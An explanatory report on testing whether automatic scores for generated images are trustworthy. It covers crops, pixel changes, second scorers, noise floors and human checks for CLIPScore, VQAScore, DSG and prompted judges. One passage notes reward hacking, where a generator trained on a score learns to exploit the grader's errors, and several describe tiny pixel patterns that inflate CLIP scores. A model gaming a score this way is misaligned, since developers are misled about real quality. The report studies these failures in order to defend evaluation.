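# Testing whether automatic scores for generated images can be trusted: crops, image changes, second scorers and human spot-checks

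## How models grade images, and what a robustness check asks

In automatic evaluation of generated images, a model rather than a person judges how good an image is or how well it matches the prompt. This model, the grader, takes an image and a text and returns a score or a verdict. Developers use such scores to pick the best of several outputs, rank image generators and steer their training. People can do the same work, but *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko* (Wiles, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that human annotation is slow and expensive. A robustness check tests whether an automatic score can be trusted for these uses. The tester deliberately changes one thing, such as the image or the grader, and records what happens to the score.

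*Re-Thinking the Automatic Evaluation of Image-Text Alignment in Text-to-Image Models* (Zhang and Wan, 2025) used VQAScore, a widely used grader, to score two versions of a generated picture of a green hot rod sculpture on a city sidewalk. The second version was a copy with 1 added to every pixel value below 255, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, a change too small to see. One version scored 43.85 out of 100 and the other 33.49. This was the largest gap in the paper's test of VQAScore, and the average gap was far smaller. Still, both versions show the same scene, so at least one of the scores must be off by five points or more, and a developer who had only one of them would have no way to notice the error.

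### From an image to a number

The simplest graders are embedding metrics, which compare image and text as vectors. The best known is CLIPScore. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, designed it to judge captions written for photographs, and researchers later turned it around to judge images made from prompts. It relies on CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million images and captions from the web. CLIP has one network for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a single vector (512 numbers in the version that Hessel and colleagues used). Training pulled the vectors of true pairs together and pushed those of mismatched pairs apart. To score an image, one computes the cosine of the angle between its vector v and the text's vector c, replaces any negative value with zero, and multiplies by 2.5:

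CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

The factor of 2.5 only stretches the scale. Hessel and colleagues observed cosines between roughly 0 and 0.4, and multiplying by 2.5 spreads that range over 0 to 1. Some papers leave the factor out. *Faster Diffusion* (2023) reports typical values of about 0.75 with it and 0.3 without it, so CLIPScores from two papers may be on different scales. The metric takes little compute, and in 2021 one consumer graphics card could score about 4,000 pairs a minute. A known weakness is that the text vector retains little about word order. *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (Lin, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) notes that CLIP conflates a horse eating grass with grass eating a horse.

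Lin and colleagues proposed VQAScore as a remedy. It belongs to the question-answering metrics, which ask a model whether the image shows what the prompt requested. VQAScore inserts the whole prompt into a fixed question, "Does this figure show '{text}'? Please answer yes or no." A model that accepts both images and text then processes the picture and the question. Before such a model produces its first word, it assigns a probability to every word it might produce, and VQAScore is the probability of "Yes":

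VQAScore = P("Yes" | image, question)

Papers often multiply this by 100, which is where 43.85 comes from. The number is roughly the model's confidence that the picture satisfies the prompt as a whole. It does not mean that 44% of the prompt appears in the picture, and it does not show which part failed.

Other question-answering metrics, such as TIFA and DSG, have a language model break the prompt into small questions. A second model answers each question from the image, and the score is the share of answers that match the expected ones. For the prompt "parent pointing at child", the TIFA questions cover who is pointing and who is being pointed at. DSG (short for Davidsonian Scene Graph) uses yes/no questions, and the expected answer is always yes. Wiles and colleagues illustrate this with a prompt for a cartoon cat in a professor's outfit that is writing a book with a given title. The five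 questions are whether there is a cat, whether it is a cartoon, whether it wears the outfit, whether it is writing, and whether the title is right. An image that gets four yeses and one no scores 0.8, and the developer can see from the no what went wrong.

With N questions, the score can only change in steps of 1/N, so changing one answer from yes to no lowers it by 20 points out of 100 for the cat example and by 50 points for a prompt with two questions. Newer variants such as Soft-TIFA remove these steps by averaging the probabilities of "yes". The questions may also be poor. Lin and colleagues found that DSG turned a prompt about a happy person on the phone and an angry person sitting down into "is the someone happy?"

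The fixed "yes" causes trouble of its own, as Ramos, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *DEPICT*, show. Take a prompt for a street without cars and the question "Are there cars?" A faithful image gets a "no" and loses points for it. Their metric, DEPICT, answers each question twice, once from the image and once from the prompt alone, and scores the chance that the two answers agree:

a = P(yes | image) × P(yes | prompt) + P(no | image) × P(no | prompt)

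If the model gives "no" a probability of 0.95 and "yes" 0.05 both times, the empty street scores 0.905. A rule that always expects "yes" would give it 0.05. DEPICT then averages these scores over the questions, giving more weight to questions the prompt answers clearly, and combines the average with a whole-prompt probability like VQAScore's.

A prompted judge is a general multimodal model that receives written instructions and writes out its verdict. VIEScore, an early example, prompted GPT-4 Vision to output a score. *MINOS* (2025) has the judge write a short analysis and then a rating from 1 to 5. Other judges choose the better of two images. Prompted judges are flexible because a developer can write a rubric for anything, including lighting, anatomy or whether an edit left the background unchanged. The drawback is that the score is generated text. Lin (2024) writes in *VQAScore* that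 such judges often give most image-text pairs similar scores, such as 90, whether or not the image matches the text. If the model samples its words at random, repeating the same request can also return a different score.

Preference models are trained to predict which images people will like. ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 start from CLIP or BLIP, a similar model, and are trained further on human ratings of generated images or on people's choices between them. Their scores reflect more than how well an image matches its prompt, because people also favor images that look good. According to Ramos and colleagues, newer trained evaluators start from a larger vision-language model and learn from human ratings or from a stronger model's judgments. The learned score depends on the model and the data used to produce it.

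All of these kinds remain in use in 2026. Ramos and colleagues' October comparison includes CLIPScore, DSG, Soft-TIFA, VQAScore, ImageReward, PickScore and several newer trained evaluators. CLIPScore is now mostly a baseline, although *VDE Bench* (2026), a benchmark for editing images of documents, still reports CLIP similarity and uses text-recognition software to check the exact wording. Prompted judges are common because any current multimodal model can serve as one without extra training.

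The model inside the metric has changed most. Ramos and colleagues ran the question-answering metrics on eleven recent models from the Qwen, InternVL and Gemma families. When they replaced VQAScore's original 2024 model with Qwen3-VL-4B, its rank correlation with human ratings on one benchmark rose from 0.553 to 0.628. "VQAScore" therefore names a procedure that can use different models, and a robustness result for one model may not hold for another.

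### What the grader receives

A grader rarely processes the original image file. Software first fits the image to the model's input size, which can remove content specified in the prompt.

CLIP is the clearest example of a scoring model that receives only part of an image. Its standard preparation, which *Composed Image Retrieval using Contrastive Learning and Task-oriented CLIP-based Features* (2023) describes, shrinks the image until its shorter side fits the model's input and then keeps the central square. With an input of 224 pixels, a 1920×1080 picture becomes about 398×224, and the software keeps only the middle 224×224. This is about 56% of the area, and the crop removes the equivalent of a 420-pixel strip from each side of the original. If the prompt asks for a lighthouse at the far left and a sailing boat at the far right, the crop removes the areas where they should appear, so CLIPScore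 is the same whether or not the generator drew them. A 4:3 picture keeps 75% of its area and a 21:9 picture keeps 43%. An upright phone picture loses its top and bottom instead.

The square left after cropping loses fine detail. The version of CLIP that Hessel and colleagues used divides it into a 7×7 grid of patches, so each patch covers about 154×154 pixels of the 1920×1080 original. A street sign 40 pixels high in the original shrinks to about 8 pixels.

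Padding and squashing also make an image square, but each has a drawback. Padding adds blank bars, which keeps all the content but leaves a 16:9 picture only 224×126 useful pixels. Squashing keeps the whole image but distorts it. The documentation of OpenCLIP, an open-source implementation of CLIP, lists squashing for the SigLIP models, but the default is to resize the shorter side and take a central crop. That default is reasonable for photographs. When *Boosting Text-to-Chart Retrieval through Training with Synthesized Semantic Insights* (2025) replaced the crop with a direct resize, two CLIP-style models lost 0.9 and 1.5 percentage points on average at matching natural images with text. Cropping is less suitable for charts, because it removes the titles and axis labels at their edges. The same is presumably true of generated posters and slides.

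Current multimodal models generally take in the whole image, within a size limit. According to OpenAI's guide to image inputs, GPT-6 Astra covers an image with patches of 32×32 pixels, up to 2,500 of them at the "high" detail setting. A 1920×1080 picture needs 2,040 patches and passes unchanged, while a 2048×2048 picture would need 4,096 and is shrunk to 1600×1600. The default setting keeps the original size for all but very large images, and "low" shrinks the picture to fit within 512×512. For the older GPT-4o at high detail, the software fits the image into a 2048-pixel square, reduces the shorter side to 768 pixels and covers the result with 512×512 tiles. A 1920×1080 picture needs six tiles.

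Claude has two resolution tiers. According to Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, the standard tier shrinks a 1920×1080 picture to 1456×819, then pads the right and bottom edges until the width and height are multiples of 28 pixels. The high-resolution tier keeps the picture at its original size. Google's *Media resolution* lists a default budget of 1,120 tokens (units of model input) per image for Gemini 3 and Gemini 4, with settings from 280 to 2,240. Google's *Image understanding* also describes splitting larger images into tiles, with a 960×540 picture becoming six tiles.

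So the missing lighthouse is mainly a problem with CLIP-style metrics, but any grader that shrinks its input can lose the street sign. The detail setting is also part of the grader, because the same judge receives different pictures at "low" and "high". Size limits can have odd effects near their thresholds. In Anthropic's example, a scanned page of 1075×1520 pixels shrinks to 924×1307 although neither side exceeds the maximum length. Even a narrow border or a slight shift moves every object relative to the patches, which is one plausible way for a change that no viewer would notice to alter a score.

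### Four properties of a score

Write J(p, I) for the score that a grader J gives to image I for prompt p.

A grader is invariant if its score stays the same under harmless changes, which are changes that don't affect the quality being graded. If I′ is a harmlessly changed copy of I, then J(p, I′) should equal J(p, I), and Zhang and Wan measure the absolute difference between the two scores. They call this property robustness, but they also use that word for a second requirement, that the ranking of several generators should stay the same when the random seed changes. The seed is the number that determines the noise from which a generator starts, so a new seed produces a new image. The second requirement therefore concerns the stability of the whole evaluation, not the invariance of its grader.

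A score is sensitive if it falls under damaging changes, which introduce an error that the grader should penalise. Hessel and colleagues ran an early test of sensitivity by changing captions rather than images. They paired correct captions with versions that had one noun phrase wrong, such as "bicycle" where the photograph shows a motorcycle, and counted how often CLIPScore ranked the correct caption higher.

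The noise floor is how much the score varies when nothing relevant has changed. It can be measured as the spread of scores when the same grader scores the same image and prompt several times. For CLIPScore the spread should be practically zero, because the same file and software produce the same vectors. For a prompted judge it may be several points, in which case a shift of that size after a harmless change is not evidence that the change affected the score.

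Most papers report how well a grader agrees with people. This can be measured as a rank correlation, which is 1 when the grader and people put the images in exactly the same order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated, or as the share of image pairs in which the grader prefers the image that people prefer. Either figure means little unless the reader knows the task and the form people used to rate the images. Wiles and colleagues distinguish three tasks: ranking generators, choosing between two images, and rating one image. A grader that does well on one may do badly on another. The rating form can also change the human result. On one of their prompt sets, the generator Imagen had the lowest average when people rated images from 1 to 5, but Stable Diffusion 1.5 had the lowest when people answered detailed questions about the same images.

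Zhang and Wan object that earlier work on these metrics validated them only by their agreement with people. They are right, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that true quality varies across a set of images with a standard deviation of 20 points, and that the grader adds an error with a standard deviation of 10, which takes a new value whenever the pixels change slightly. The correlation between score and true quality is 20/√(20² + 10²), or about 0.89, higher than any correlation in the main comparison by Ramos and colleagues. Yet the difference between the scores of two harmlessly altered copies of one image would have a standard deviation of about 14 points. If two images truly differ by 5 points, and the errors follow a normal distribution, the grader puts them in the wrong order about 36% of the time. The correlation is high because most images in the set differ by far more than the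 error, which is not true of the similar outputs a developer might be choosing between.

Agreement with human raters does not guarantee sensitivity either, because a test set contains only some of the errors a grader might miss. If no test image shows a hand with six fingers, a grader that misses extra fingers can still agree with the raters. A study that queries the grader only once per image also cannot measure the noise floor, so it cannot separate random variation from real disagreement with the raters, since both affect the same correlation. These gaps matter more when a generator is trained to optimise the score, because it can then learn to exploit the grader's errors, which is known as reward hacking.

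Invariance alone is weak evidence that a grader can be trusted. A grader that gives every image a score of 70 is perfectly invariant and has no noise, but it is useless. A tester therefore needs several checks, each varying something different.

| Check | What varies | What stays fixed | Failure it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated query | Nothing; the tester asks again | Image, prompt, grader | A score that moves by itself |
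| Multi-crop scoring | The part of the image that the grader receives | Original image, prompt, grader | A score that depends on one region or misses small details |
| Harmless change | Pixels or file format, but not the graded quality | Depicted content, prompt, grader | Lack of invariance; reversed rankings |
| Damaging change | One deliberate error | Rest of the image, prompt, grader | Blindness to that error |
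| Secondary scorer | The grader | Images, prompts | Gains that only the first grader registers |
| Human spot-check | People judge in place of the model | Images, prompts, quality in question | Errors that several graders share |

Whether a change to an image is harmless depends on what the score is meant to measure. Mirroring a picture of a dog is harmless unless the prompt puts the dog on the left or the picture contains writing. A slight blur doesn't change the number of dogs, but it should lower a score for sharpness. Crops are the hardest to classify, because cutting off a strip of empty sky is harmless unless the prompt asks for a bird there.

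## Scoring several crops of the same image

Multi-crop scoring tests whether a score depends on the exact framing of a picture. The tester cuts k slightly different pieces out of one image, runs the grader on each with the same prompt, and reports the mean, the spread and the lowest score. If the scores are x₁ to x_k, the mean m and the standard deviation s are

m = (x₁ + … + x_k) / k

s = √( Σ(xᵢ − m)² / (k − 1) )

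Suppose that eight crops score 71, 74, 69, 73, 72, 52, 70 and 75. The mean is 69.5 and the standard deviation is 7.3, but seven scores lie within 6 points of each other and the eighth is far lower. The tester should open the crop that scored 52. If it cuts off an object that the prompt names, the low score is correct and the crop was a bad choice. If it shows the same content as the others, the grader is unstable.

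The lowest score is hard to interpret without the number of crops, k, because more crops give more chances of a low score. If scores are normally distributed, the lowest of 8 is on average about 1.4 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 32 about 2.1. With a prompted judge, part of the spread between crops is the noise floor, the variation between repeated scores of the same crop. If the standard deviation is 5 points across crops and 3 across repeated queries on a single crop, cropping accounts for √(5² − 3²) = 4 points. Crops for a CLIP-style grader should be square, because the software would otherwise cut them to their central square.

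### Averages over altered copies

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *FuseDream*, averaged CLIP scores over copies altered in several random ways, rather than over crops alone. They made pictures by adjusting an image generator's input to maximise CLIP's score for a text, and found that the score could rise without the picture matching the text any better. In one test, they started from a generated dog and optimised for "A photo of a cat". The score rose and the colours shifted slightly, but the picture still showed a dog. In another, they raised a photograph's score sharply with a tiny change to its pixels that left it looking almost identical.

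Their remedy, AugCLIP, is an expectation:

AugCLIP(p, I) = E[ CLIP(p, I′) ], with I′ drawn at random from π(· | I)

Here CLIP(p, I′) is the plain cosine similarity between the prompt p and the picture I′, and π is a procedure that makes randomly altered copies of the image I by changing its colours, shifting it, resizing it and blanking out a patch (cutout). In practice, one averages the similarity over a limited number of copies.

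A pixel pattern that fools CLIP depends on exact pixel values and positions. Shifting the picture moves the pattern, resizing blends neighbouring pixels, and cutout may delete part of it. To raise AugCLIP, a pattern must work on most of the altered copies at once, which is much harder than working on one image. A picture that really shows a cat still shows one in nearly every copy. When Liu and colleagues optimised AugCLIP instead, the dog soon turned into a white cat. The plain score rose about as much as before, whereas optimising the plain score had not raised AugCLIP in the same way. An image with a high plain score and a low AugCLIP score is therefore suspect.

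In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) tested how vulnerable plain CLIP is to attack when it picks which of two images looks more like a third. One version agreed with people 85.1% of the time, but 0% of the time after an attack that changed each pixel value by at most 4 on a scale from 0 to 255.

A generator trained directly on AugCLIP could still learn patterns that survive the alterations. Some alterations can also remove what the prompt asks for. A strong colour change can turn a blue dog another colour, and cutout can cover the only cat in the picture.

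### How much CLIP varies between crops

Even mild crops can change CLIP's output a lot. In *Zero-Shot Visual Classification with Guided Cropping*, Saranrittichai, Munoz and colleagues (2023) took ten random crops of each test photograph, keeping 90 to 100% of its width, and used CLIP to choose among 919 object classes. The right class had an average probability of 0.55, with a standard deviation across crops of around 0.2. All ten crops led to the same class for only about 60% of the photographs.

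These are class probabilities, which exaggerate small changes in cosine similarity. CLIP multiplies its cosine similarities by about 100 before converting them to probabilities, so a change of 0.01 in one of them changes the odds between two classes by a factor of 2.7. The same change alters CLIPScore by only 0.025. The experiment is good evidence that near-identical crops can reverse a close decision, but it doesn't reliably show how much a CLIPScore will change.

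Averaging over eleven random crops raised accuracy slightly, from 63.6% to 64.4% with the smallest CLIP model in the study and from 75.2% to 75.3% with the largest. Saranrittichai and colleagues also tried placing the crops around the likely object. A separate detector drew a box around it, and the eleven crops grew in even steps from that box to the whole picture, so the area near the object counted most. On photographs where the object filled at most a fifth of the frame, the smallest model's accuracy was 52.8% with the whole picture, 53.5% with random crops and 56.0% with these multi-margin crops.

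So the position of the crops mattered more than their number. But detector-guided crops are risky for grading generated images, because the detector returns its best box for each class it searches for. If the generator left an object out, the crop will centre on whatever most resembles it.

### The error that all crops share

Why does averaging help so little? Let q be the true quality of an image, and split the grader's error on crop i into two parts. One part, b, is the same for every crop of that image. The other, eᵢ, changes from crop to crop. The total error has variance σ², of which b contributes a share r and eᵢ the rest, so r is also the correlation between the errors on two crops. The mean score is

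m = q + b + (e₁ + … + e_k) / k

If the eᵢ are independent, averaging divides their variance by k. It does nothing to b. Hence

Var(m − q) = rσ² + (1 − r)σ²/k = σ² (r + (1 − r)/k)

If a grader's error has a standard deviation of 4 points and its errors on different crops of the same image have a correlation of r = 0.6, averaging eight crops gives a variance of 16 × (0.6 + 0.4/8) = 10.4, or a standard deviation of 3.2 points. Averaging two crops gives 3.6 points, and averaging unlimited crops would give 3.1. If the errors were independent (r = 0), eight crops would reduce the standard deviation from 4 points to 1.4.

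The spread between crops also gives no information about b. In this example, the crops of one image differ with a standard deviation of 4 × √0.4, or 2.5 points. A tester who divides that by √8 would report a standard error of 0.9, but the real error is more than three times as large. To estimate r, the tester needs human ratings on the same scale to calculate the grader's error on each crop.

The error that the crops share is the grader's own mistake about the image. If a model can't tell five fingers from six, every crop that shows the hand will get the same undeserved score. Sukumar and Thayasiyam (2026), in *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See*, give a sense of how common such errors are. They made 64 random crops of each photograph and averaged CLIP's predictions. Among the photographs that CLIP still got wrong, it misclassified all 64 crops in 27 to 51% of cases, depending on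 the dataset and model.

### When a crop changes the right answer

Cropping often changes how well an image matches its prompt, although this report has so far treated it as harmless. If the prompt asks for five birds and the crop removes one at the edge, a good grader should lower the score. In the earlier example, no square crop can contain both the lighthouse and the sailing boat, so every square crop fails the prompt, and averaging their scores would penalise an image that matches the prompt.

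Cropping can make some statements about position false. "The dog is left of the cat" stays true in any crop that keeps both animals, but "the dog is in the centre" may not. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) treated shifts, rotations and crops as content-preserving when testing multimodal models, but listed questions about spatial relations as a partial exception.

Small random crops can miss their subject. *Re-labeling ImageNet* (2021) estimated that 8% of the crops in standard image-classifier training contain no part of the labelled object. The overlap between the crop and the object's bounding box was more than half of the area they cover together in only 23.5% of crops. Choosing crops carefully doesn't fully solve this. *InCue* (2026) compared methods for picking a half-image window to answer a question about a picture, and the best method's window contained the target for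 83.2% of the questions.

The effect of a crop depends on what it removes. *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026) found this in a related task, detecting AI-generated images from social media. Cropping reduced the detection rate of general multimodal models by an average of 12.8 percentage points. On 12 posts where the crop removed both a sign of generation, such as a watermark, and the text describing the claim, the rate fell by 44.8 points. On 35 posts where it removed neither, the rate rose by 1.1 points.

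Cropping out an object's surroundings can also make it harder to recognize. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) tested classifiers on tight crops around single objects, which covered a third of the image on average. Accuracy fell by as much as 33.5% for one model trained on whole photographs and by much less for multimodal models. Crops with more context recovered about 10%.

Any crop can affect an image's score for beauty or composition. *CropReward* (2026) used scores based on human preferences to compare 14 models that crop pictures to improve them. Several had negative average scores, meaning that their crops tended to make the composition worse. Keeping more of the picture did not guarantee a better result: the best model kept about 72% of the area, and another that kept 87% did worse. Random crops will almost certainly change the composition too, since even models built to crop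 well often make it worse.

### Crops against full images

When people and graders judge only a crop, the result may not hold for the whole picture. *Evaluation of Objective Image Quality Metrics for High-Fidelity Image Compression* (Mohammadi, Jenadeleh and colleagues, 2025) compared how well 27 quality metrics agreed with human ratings when run on crops and on full images. People had rated 300 compressed versions of five source images, but had seen only crops of 620×800 pixels. For about half of the metrics, agreement did not differ significantly between crops and full images. The others did better on the crops, which is unsurprising since people had rated those, and the gap was small for several of the strongest metrics.

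This is mildly reassuring about compression, which usually affects the whole picture. It is less informative about generated images, where the only fault may be one malformed hand. The study's metrics also compare each picture with an undamaged original, which a generated image doesn't have.

In *Q-Probe*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) study local faults. They built a test set of more than 3,000 very large images, most at 4K resolution or above, with defects such as blocky patches added in places. Six specialists each scored the whole image from 1 to 5, then inspected it up close and subtracted 1 to 2 points for a defect on the main subject and 0.2 to 0.5 for one in the background. They subtracted nothing for a background that was naturally out of focus.

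The model, Q-Probe, follows a similar routine. It starts from the whole image, can request enlarged crops over several turns, and then gives a score. Its rank correlation with the specialists was 0.801, against 0.517 for the best of the models without this routine. Some of that gap may come from Q-Probe's training on images with similar defects. On a set of ordinary smartphone photographs, the two models were close, at 0.892 and 0.875.

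Li and colleagues also describe two ways crops mislead a grader. A deliberately blurred background looks like a defect once the sharp foreground is cropped out. And a model trained only on crops of damaged areas learns to associate crops with low quality, so it marks down clean crops too. When the training crops showed only damage, the correlation on the large images was 0.578. It rose to 0.767 when the crops covered some of the damage and some normal areas, and to 0.801 when they covered all of the damage along with normal surroundings. Q-Probe still made errors, such as mistaking a busy street behind a car for a processing fault. A tester can check any grader for a bias against crops by scoring crops of pictures that people have judged clean.

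### Prompted judges

Few studies test how much a prompted judge's rating of a generated image changes from crop to crop. The closest evidence concerns short answers to questions about pictures. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) padded images with up to 16 black pixels on every side or cropped them by as much. The crops rarely removed anything relevant. They tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 560 images. The changes altered 8% of GPT-4o's answers and 7% of Gemini's, and at least one answer changed for 18% of the images with GPT-4o and 17% with Gemini.

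These rates may not apply to current judges, because both models are old and the questions came from a benchmark designed to be tricky. But the task is close to what TIFA and DSG do. If each answer independently had an 8% chance of changing, a five-question prompt would have a 34% chance of at least one changed answer, and each change would move the score by 20 points out of 100.

Developers already give crops to judges, but mainly to show details. *JoLT* (2026), which introduces a method for generating very large images, compared its outputs with those of other methods by giving a judge one full view and four crops of each picture. The judge chose the picture whose local content fitted the scene better. It compared each pair in both orders, and contradictory choices counted as a tie. The four crops cover 14% of a 4096×4096 picture, and without a second set, one can't say how much the verdict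 depended on which areas were cropped. *PixVerve* (2026) used a judge to rate a single patch for noise and artefacts, with the whole image and the patch's coordinates as reference. Both designs give the judge the context it needs to recognise an intentionally blurred background.

If a judge writes out its scores, a tester can also average inside the model, before the score is written. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Small Vision-Language Models* (2025) averaged the probabilities of each next word over several altered copies of the input, and found that altering the input gave more useful variety than randomly sampling words from the same input. This averaging gives one steadier answer, but the tester can't see how much the scores vary between copies unless the copies are also scored separately.

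### Choosing crops, padding or tiles

How tightly an image can be cropped safely depends on how close the things named in the prompt are to its edges. A crop that keeps a fraction c of the width can remove at most 1 − c from one side, and the same holds for the height. If everything the prompt names lies at least 6% of the width or height from each edge, any crop that keeps 94% of both dimensions is safe, and it keeps about 88% of the area. The crops of Saranrittichai and colleagues kept 90% of the width, so they could cut an object less than a tenth of the width from the edge.

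When nobody can check the margins, large crops are the better default. Sukumar and Thayasiyam tested ways of choosing which of their 64 crops to trust, which covered 8 to 100% of the picture. CLIP's confidence was a poor guide for the photographs where the choice mattered most, those that were misclassified by averaging the crops but classified correctly from at least one crop. For these, CLIP's confidence was higher for a correct crop than an incorrect one only 50.3% of the time, no better than chance. Ranking crops partly by their area improved accuracy on 14 of 15 datasets, though by only one percentage point on average, and the researchers could not explain why it worked. A tester should still fix the crops in advance rather than keep the ones with the most confident or highest scores.

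If something important touches the edge, padding is safer than cropping. Adding a border of, say, 4, 8 or 16 pixels shifts every object relative to the model's patches without removing anything. Padding suits scores for counts and positions, but it suits composition scores less well because a visible border changes the design.

Tiles are useful for details that become too small when the full image is resized. A 40-pixel street sign in a 1920×1080 picture is about 8 pixels high after CLIP's usual resizing, but 20 pixels high in a 448×448 tile shrunk to 224×224. Neighbouring tiles must overlap by at least the size of the largest detail of interest, or a boundary may cut through it. A side of length W needs (W − w)/(t − w) tiles, rounded up, where t is the side of a tile and w is the overlap. With an overlap of 100 pixels, the example needs 6 tiles across and 3 down, so the grader must run 18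 times.

These 18 scores shouldn't be averaged, because 17 of the tiles may rightly contain no sign. The highest score is more informative, but it is prone to false alarms. If the grader wrongly finds a sign in 2% of empty tiles, independently, it will find at least one false sign among 18 empty tiles about 30% of the time. A human check or a second look at the highest-scoring tile can settle whether it contains a sign.

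| Quality in question | What to score | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Main subject or overall style | Whole image and large crops | Mean, spread and lowest score |
| Number or position of objects | Whole image with several widths of padding | Mean, spread and lowest score |
| Composition | Whole image only | The score, with its noise floor |
| Small object or writing | Whole image and overlapping tiles | Highest tile score, after a check of that tile |
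| Local defects | Tiles, with the whole image as context | Lowest tile score and where the tile lies |

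## Harmless changes: tests of embedding and question-answering metrics

A lower score after cropping may be correct, because the crop may have removed something the prompt describes. Adding 1 to every pixel value or shifting the picture by two pixels removes nothing that matters, so if either change alters the score a lot, the grader is wrong.

### Adding 1 to every pixel value

Zhang and Wan ran the simplest test of this kind. They used Stable Diffusion 3 to generate an image for each of 1,000 prompts from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. They scored every image before and after adding 1 to its pixel values, and inspected several pairs to confirm that the two versions looked the same. The largest VQAScore change in the table is for the image of the green hot rod.

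| Metric | Mean absolute change | Largest change | Gap between best and worst generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQAScore | 0.44 | 10.36 | 14.92 |
| CLIPScore | 0.74 | 7.30 | 0.63 |
| DSG | 3.09 | 50.00 | 10.43 |

The last column comes from their comparison of four generators on the same prompts, at one random seed. It is needed because the generators' scores are spread more widely on some metrics than on others. Their average VQAScores ranged from 76 to 91, while their average CLIPScores were all between 25.7 and 26.4. A typical score change was 3% of the gap between the best and worst generator for VQAScore, 30% for DSG and more than 100% for CLIPScore.

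DSG's changes are large because its score moves in steps. If a typical prompt has five questions, each changed answer moves the score by 20 points, so a mean change of 3.09 amounts to one changed answer in every six or seven images.

### Why changes to single images can cancel

CLIPScore looks useless for ranking generators if an invisible change moves it by 0.74 and the best and worst generators are only 0.63 apart. But 0.74 is an average of absolute values. If four scores change by +2, −1, −2 and +1, the mean absolute change is 1.5 and the average score stays where it was. What moves a benchmark result is the mean signed change over the N images:

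D = (1/N) × Σ [J(pᵢ, I′ᵢ) − J(pᵢ, Iᵢ)]

If the changes are independent and normally distributed around zero, a mean absolute change of 0.74 implies a standard deviation of 0.93, and the average over 1,000 images would typically move by only 0.03. That is far too little to close the gap of 0.63, but it might reverse the order of the two lowest generators, which are 0.02 apart. If every score instead rose by 0.74, the average would rise by the same amount, but the ranking could change only if some generators gained more than others. Zhang and Wan report only absolute changes, and only for Stable Diffusion 3, so their data don't show whether this happens. Their result is stronger evidence against using CLIPScore to choose between two single images that score within a point of each other.

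They also generated all the images again with two other seeds. VQAScore ranked the four generators in the same order each time. With CLIPScore, PixArt-Sigma ranked third with two of the three seeds but scored 0.01 points below Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the other. With DSG, PixArt-Sigma and Stable Diffusion XL swapped ranks once.

Zhang and Wan argue that narrow margins can't fully explain this. At one seed, PixArt-Sigma led Stable Diffusion 1.5 by 0.13 points of CLIPScore and trailed Stable Diffusion XL by 0.10, yet it changed order with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and not with Stable Diffusion XL. This argument is weak, because over all three seeds PixArt-Sigma was on average 0.05 points from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.12 from Stable Diffusion XL. A more serious problem for CLIPScore is that it barely separated PixArt-Sigma from Stable Diffusion 1.5, while VQAScore put PixArt-Sigma 9 to 11 points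 ahead at every seed.

A generator can also have a clearly higher average score without scoring higher on most prompts. Zhang and Wan check for this with a dominance ratio, the share of prompts on which one generator scores higher than the other. At one seed, PixArt-Sigma had an average VQAScore of 87.16 and Stable Diffusion XL 86.01, a statistically significant difference. Yet Stable Diffusion XL scored higher on 50% of the prompts and PixArt-Sigma on 49%, so PixArt-Sigma must have won by larger margins than it lost by. Stable Diffusion 3's average was about 4.5 points above Stable Diffusion XL's, but it scored higher on only 60% of prompts.

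### Flips, moved objects and wording

Agarwal, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?*, made larger changes and tracked their direction. They studied captions for photographs rather than prompts for generated images. Their five metrics were CLIPScore, the similar PAC-S, the trained caption evaluators UMIC and FLEUR, and a GPT-5 judge with a fixed rubric and no random sampling. Most of the photographs showed one main object, with a caption such as "There is a dog."

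Turning the photograph upside down raised the median score by 6 to 7% with every metric, and it is unclear why. Rotating it by 10 degrees raised the score by 4 to 5%. The researchers also cut out the object and pasted it elsewhere on the same background. The score was 8 to 9% higher with the object at the bottom right than at the top left. This difference hardly changed when they discarded the roughest composites, so visible seams don't explain it. Blurring the photograph had a much smaller effect than moving the object.

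Three people judged each of 480 pairs to check that the changes were harmless. A majority accepted the caption for both versions in 97.3% of the pairs, and called the two versions equally good in 96.6%. These results support the test for matching captions to pictures, but they don't carry over to every score of a generated image. For example, an upside-down dog still fits the caption "There is a dog", but a generator that draws dogs upside down has a serious fault.

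Agarwal and colleagues also compared photographs by the size and type of the main object. The median CLIPScore was 0.449 for the smallest objects, 0.621 for those covering 50 to 70% of the image and 0.527 for the largest. By type, the median was 0.920 for animals and 0.826 for people. The two sets of medians can't be on the same scale, since every size group is below 0.63 and every type is above 0.82, so the order is more trustworthy than the values. Charles, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *A Diagnostic Framework for Auditing Reference-Free Vision-Language Metrics*, likewise found that CLIPScore and PAC-S favoured scenes with large objects or animals by 20 to 30%, though the two papers share two authors. These comparisons are between different photographs, which may differ in other ways too. If the effect of size is real, a generator could raise its score by drawing its subjects larger.

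Changing one adjective in the caption had effects of similar size. With the photograph unchanged, "African" lowered CLIPScore by 7.0% relative to a neutral word, while "American" raised it by 1.2%. "Expensive" lowered it by 6.2%, and "cheap" raised it by 2.0%. A photograph of an ordinary bed supports "American" no better than "African", so a penalty for unverifiable adjectives would not explain the difference. In captions that people had written, "African" still lowered the score by about 5%. The effect largely cancels when two generators are compared on the same prompts, but it distorts comparisons between prompts, such as a claim that a generator handles African scenes worse than American ones.

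### What a 37% risk of reversal means

According to Agarwal and colleagues, harmless changes can reverse the order of two systems that are 0.7% apart in up to 37% of cases. On a scale from 0 to 1 the gap is 0.007. They estimated the risk by drawing two of their measured score changes at random, δ and δ′, and counting how often the difference between them exceeded the gap:

risk = P(δ′ − δ > 0.007)

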